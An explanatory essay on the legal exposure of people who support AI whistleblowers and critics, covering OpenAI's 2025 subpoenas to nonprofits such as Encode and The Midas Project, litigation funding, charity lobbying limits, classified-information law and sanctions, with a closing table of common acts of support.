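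A company in a lawsuit can subpoena documents from people who aren't parties to it, and its own lawyers can issue the subpoena without a judge's approval. The recipient can object in writing, usually within 14 days, and the company then needs a court order to get the documents. Federal rules require lawyers to avoid unduly burdening recipients, but someone still has to read the demand, preserve the documents and draft the objection.

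### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

In 2025 OpenAI used such subpoenas against groups that had opposed its plan to restructure as a for-profit company. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a competitor, was suing to stop the plan. OpenAI had countersued, accusing him of a campaign of harassment, and in August a federal judge ruled that he must face those claims, Malay Mail (2025) reported. OpenAI was therefore entitled to look for evidence that Musk was behind attacks on the company.

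At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was LASST, which runs the legal defence fund for AI safety whistleblowers. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, names the others as Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity and The Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee.

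Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, received his subpoena from a sheriff's deputy as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces its nine requests. Most mention Musk, and two of those also cover Meta, Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. In three much broader requests, OpenAI demanded every source of Encode's funding, with amounts and dates, all documents about OpenAI's own governance, and all documents and communications about SB 53, which Encode was then helping to pass. In its subpoena to LASST, OpenAI reportedly asked about two other Californian bills, one on AI safety and one that might have blocked the restructuring.

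Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the demands. He wrote that Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether it was working with someone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He called the subpoena a routine step in litigation, not an action against Encode. He added that lawyers commonly ask for "all" documents and then negotiate, and that deputies often serve legal papers part-time. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, had earlier said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

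Calvin answered that Musk had never funded or spoken to Encode, and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that he waited to speak publicly until the governor signed SB 53 so the dispute wouldn't distract from the bill. Encode formally refused to hand over any documents and heard nothing more. Kwon later said the time for gathering evidence had ended.

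Encode's brief gave OpenAI some reason to ask about Musk, but it doesn't explain the other subpoenas. Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee, pointed out that LASST, Ekō and The Midas Project had filed no brief in the case. All three had campaigned against the restructuring, as had Page, who worked with several of the recipients. Kwon replied that groups such as The Midas Project had backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring, which raised questions about their funding. By that reasoning, OpenAI could investigate almost anyone who opposed the restructuring, including many people who dislike Musk.

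The request about SB 53 is the hardest to defend. It covered every message about the bill, whether or not the message involved Musk, and Kwon's point about negotiation applies only to recipients who can afford a negotiator. It doesn't follow that OpenAI's leaders meant to frighten anyone. The journalist Timothy Lee thought the company might have hired aggressive lawyers and supervised them badly, though he didn't consider that much better. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so was possibly "a risk to my whole career".

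No court appears to have ruled on the nonprofits' subpoenas. The closest decision came on 29 August, when a magistrate judge barred OpenAI from seeking more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company, or about Meta's role in it, until later in the case (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Field quotes a judge as saying that month that the court was reconsidering its earlier permission because of how much OpenAI was trying to obtain. Both the decision and the remark concerned the dispute with Musk rather than the nonprofits' rights, although Encode's subpoena also covered the offer and Meta. OpenAI had won the case at trial by May 2026 (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits*), but that doesn't show whether the subpoenas were proper.

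The Midas Project had published a long report on OpenAI that drew on confidential conversations with former employees. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told the media outlet A More Perfect Union that OpenAI wanted to know every former employee the group had spoken to and what it had told them, as Landymore reported in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*. Whistleblowers had a direct interest in whether Johnston complied, because OpenAI would then have learned which former staff had criticised it. LASST could have relied on lawyer–client privilege for its clients' requests for legal advice, but Johnston had no such privilege for his sources.

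The recipients also faced burdens even though they did not hand over everything OpenAI wanted. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer refused, at least one because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. The Midas Project had brought in less than $75,000 in the previous year, so a single lawsuit could probably force it to close. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

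### Paying for someone else's case

A donor may pay a whistleblower's lawyer, but the whistleblower remains the client. Under the professional rules in most American states, she must give informed consent to the payment. The donor may not interfere with the lawyer's judgment, and the lawyer must keep the client's information confidential, even from the donor. The whistleblower also decides whether to settle, so a foundation that hoped for a landmark judgment against an AI company could not stop her from accepting money and ending the case.

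Older common law treated paying for a stranger's lawsuit as a wrong. Some states keep parts of that rule, mainly against funders who want a share of the proceeds. In *NAACP v. Button* (1963), the Supreme Court gave public-interest groups constitutional protection for sponsoring lawsuits, after Virginia tried to stop the NAACP from sponsoring desegregation cases. Secret funding is often lawful too. The investor Peter Thiel secretly paid for the wrestler Hulk Hogan's privacy suit against the news site Gawker. Hogan won a $140 million verdict in 2016, which drove Gawker into bankruptcy. OpenAI's suspicion that a billionaire might be behind its critics was therefore not absurd, but the company produced little evidence for it.

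British courts usually order the loser to pay the winner's costs, and they can extend that order to a funder who controlled the case or stood to profit from it. In *Hamilton v Al Fayed* (2002), the Court of Appeal refused to make donors to a politician's failed libel suit pay the other side's costs, because the donors had given out of sympathy and had no stake in the result.

Paying a whistleblower's living expenses raises a different problem if she is also a witness. Federal law makes it a crime to give someone anything of value because of her testimony, apart from reasonable expenses and compensation for lost time. A grant that covers her rent whatever she says in court is very different from one that depends on her testifying against her former employer.

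### Lobbying and elections

American charities that can receive tax-deductible gifts, known as 501(c)(3) organisations, may lobby only within limits. By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of their work, a phrase with no precise meaning. Most can instead choose a fixed spending limit. Under this limit, a charity that spends $500,000 a year on its charitable work may spend up to $100,000 of it on lobbying, including at most $25,000 on urging the public to contact legislators. The limit rises more slowly for larger charities and stops at $1 million. Private foundations may not earmark grants for lobbying.

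Much help for whistleblowers doesn't count as lobbying. A charity can sue, complain to a regulator about a dismissal or publish a balanced study of whistleblower law without using its lobbying allowance. It can also testify about Senator Grassley's bill if a committee sends a written request for its advice, but telling senators to vote for the bill counts as lobbying.

Charities of this kind may not support or oppose any candidate for public office. A charity could criticise a senator for blocking Grassley's bill, but it might lose its tax exemption if it did so in advertisements just before an election. Political action committees can back candidates, which is one reason campaigners often run several organisations, though the charity still cannot fund the political work.

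### Classified information

Supporters face a much greater risk of criminal charges over government secrets than over company secrets. The Espionage Act applies to anyone who has national defence information without authorisation and wilfully passes it on, and it has no public-interest defence. In 2005 prosecutors charged two lobbyists who had received such information in conversation and repeated it to journalists and foreign officials. They dropped the case in 2009, after the judge required them to prove that the lobbyists had meant to do wrong. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring with Chelsea Manning to obtain and disclose defence information. Prosecutors had accused him of publishing what she gave him and encouraging her to get more.

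An AI company's test results aren't classified just because they are alarming. But AI companies increasingly work for the military, and a researcher who objects to a Pentagon project may know classified information. The Atomic Energy Act can also restrict facts about nuclear weapon design, including facts a private person worked out, so publishing a chatbot's accurate instructions for a nuclear bomb could be illegal.

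### Sanctions and services

The visa policy that the State Department used against five Europeans in December 2025 restricts where they can go but doesn't forbid anyone to help them. American foundations can still fund HateAid, and American lawyers can represent its directors.

Asset-blocking sanctions restrict a listed person's supporters as well as the person. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can declare an emergency and list people whose American property banks must freeze. The orders usually forbid Americans to provide funds, goods or services to anyone on the list, or to receive them from anyone on it. An accidental violation can bring a large civil fine, and a deliberate one carries up to 20 years in prison. The act exempts existing publications, so an American can send a listed researcher a book, but editing her next report could be a forbidden service.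 Treasury regulations usually allow some legal representation but restrict how a listed person can pay for it.

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court allowed a ban on services to foreign terrorist organisations to cover speech. American groups wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers, both on the government's list of such organisations, how to use international law and petition the United Nations. The Court held that Congress could make this a crime because even peaceful help might free resources for violence or make the organisations look legitimate. It added that the statute banned work done under the organisations' direction or in coordination with them, but not independent praise.

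Lower courts have been less deferential to the government over sanctions on the International Criminal Court. In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions over the court's investigations of American and Israeli nationals, beginning with its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Two American human rights advocates, Matthew Smith and Akila Radhakrishnan, had been helping Khan's office with crimes in Myanmar and Afghanistan, but stopped for fear of prosecution. In *Smith v. Trump* (2025), Judge Nancy Torresen of the federal court in Maine barred the government from enforcing the order against them for such work. She found that the order probably violated the First Amendment because it forbade help on matters unrelated to the United States or Israel. Her ruling protected only the two plaintiffs, so other supporters would have to bring their own cases.

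In July 2025 the government used the same powers against Francesca Albanese, an independent expert who reports to the United Nations on the Palestinian territories, although her job is largely research. It does not appear to have used them against an AI researcher. If it did, the researcher's American friends could still campaign on their own initiative, but under *Holder* their claim to constitutional protection might be weaker if the researcher directed the campaign.

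### Common acts of support

The table assumes that the supporter is in the United States.

| Act of support | Main legal question |
|---|---|
| Signing an open letter | Does it make a false factual claim about an identifiable person or company? |
| Asking an employee for a confidential document | Is the supporter inducing her to break a contract or a duty of secrecy? |
| Publishing a leaked document | Did the publisher help to obtain it, and is it a trade secret or classified? |
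| Organising a boycott | Is the aim political, or do the organisers stand to profit? |
| Protesting against a named manager | Is it speech on a public issue, or a threat or harassment? |
| Discussing a case with the whistleblower | Does any privilege apply if a court demands the messages? |
| Paying her lawyer | Has she consented, and does she still control the case? |
| Paying her living expenses | Does the money depend on what she says as a witness? |
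| Campaigning for a whistleblower bill | If a charity pays, is it within its lobbying limit? |
| Advising a researcher under sanctions | Is the advice a forbidden service, or independent speech? |
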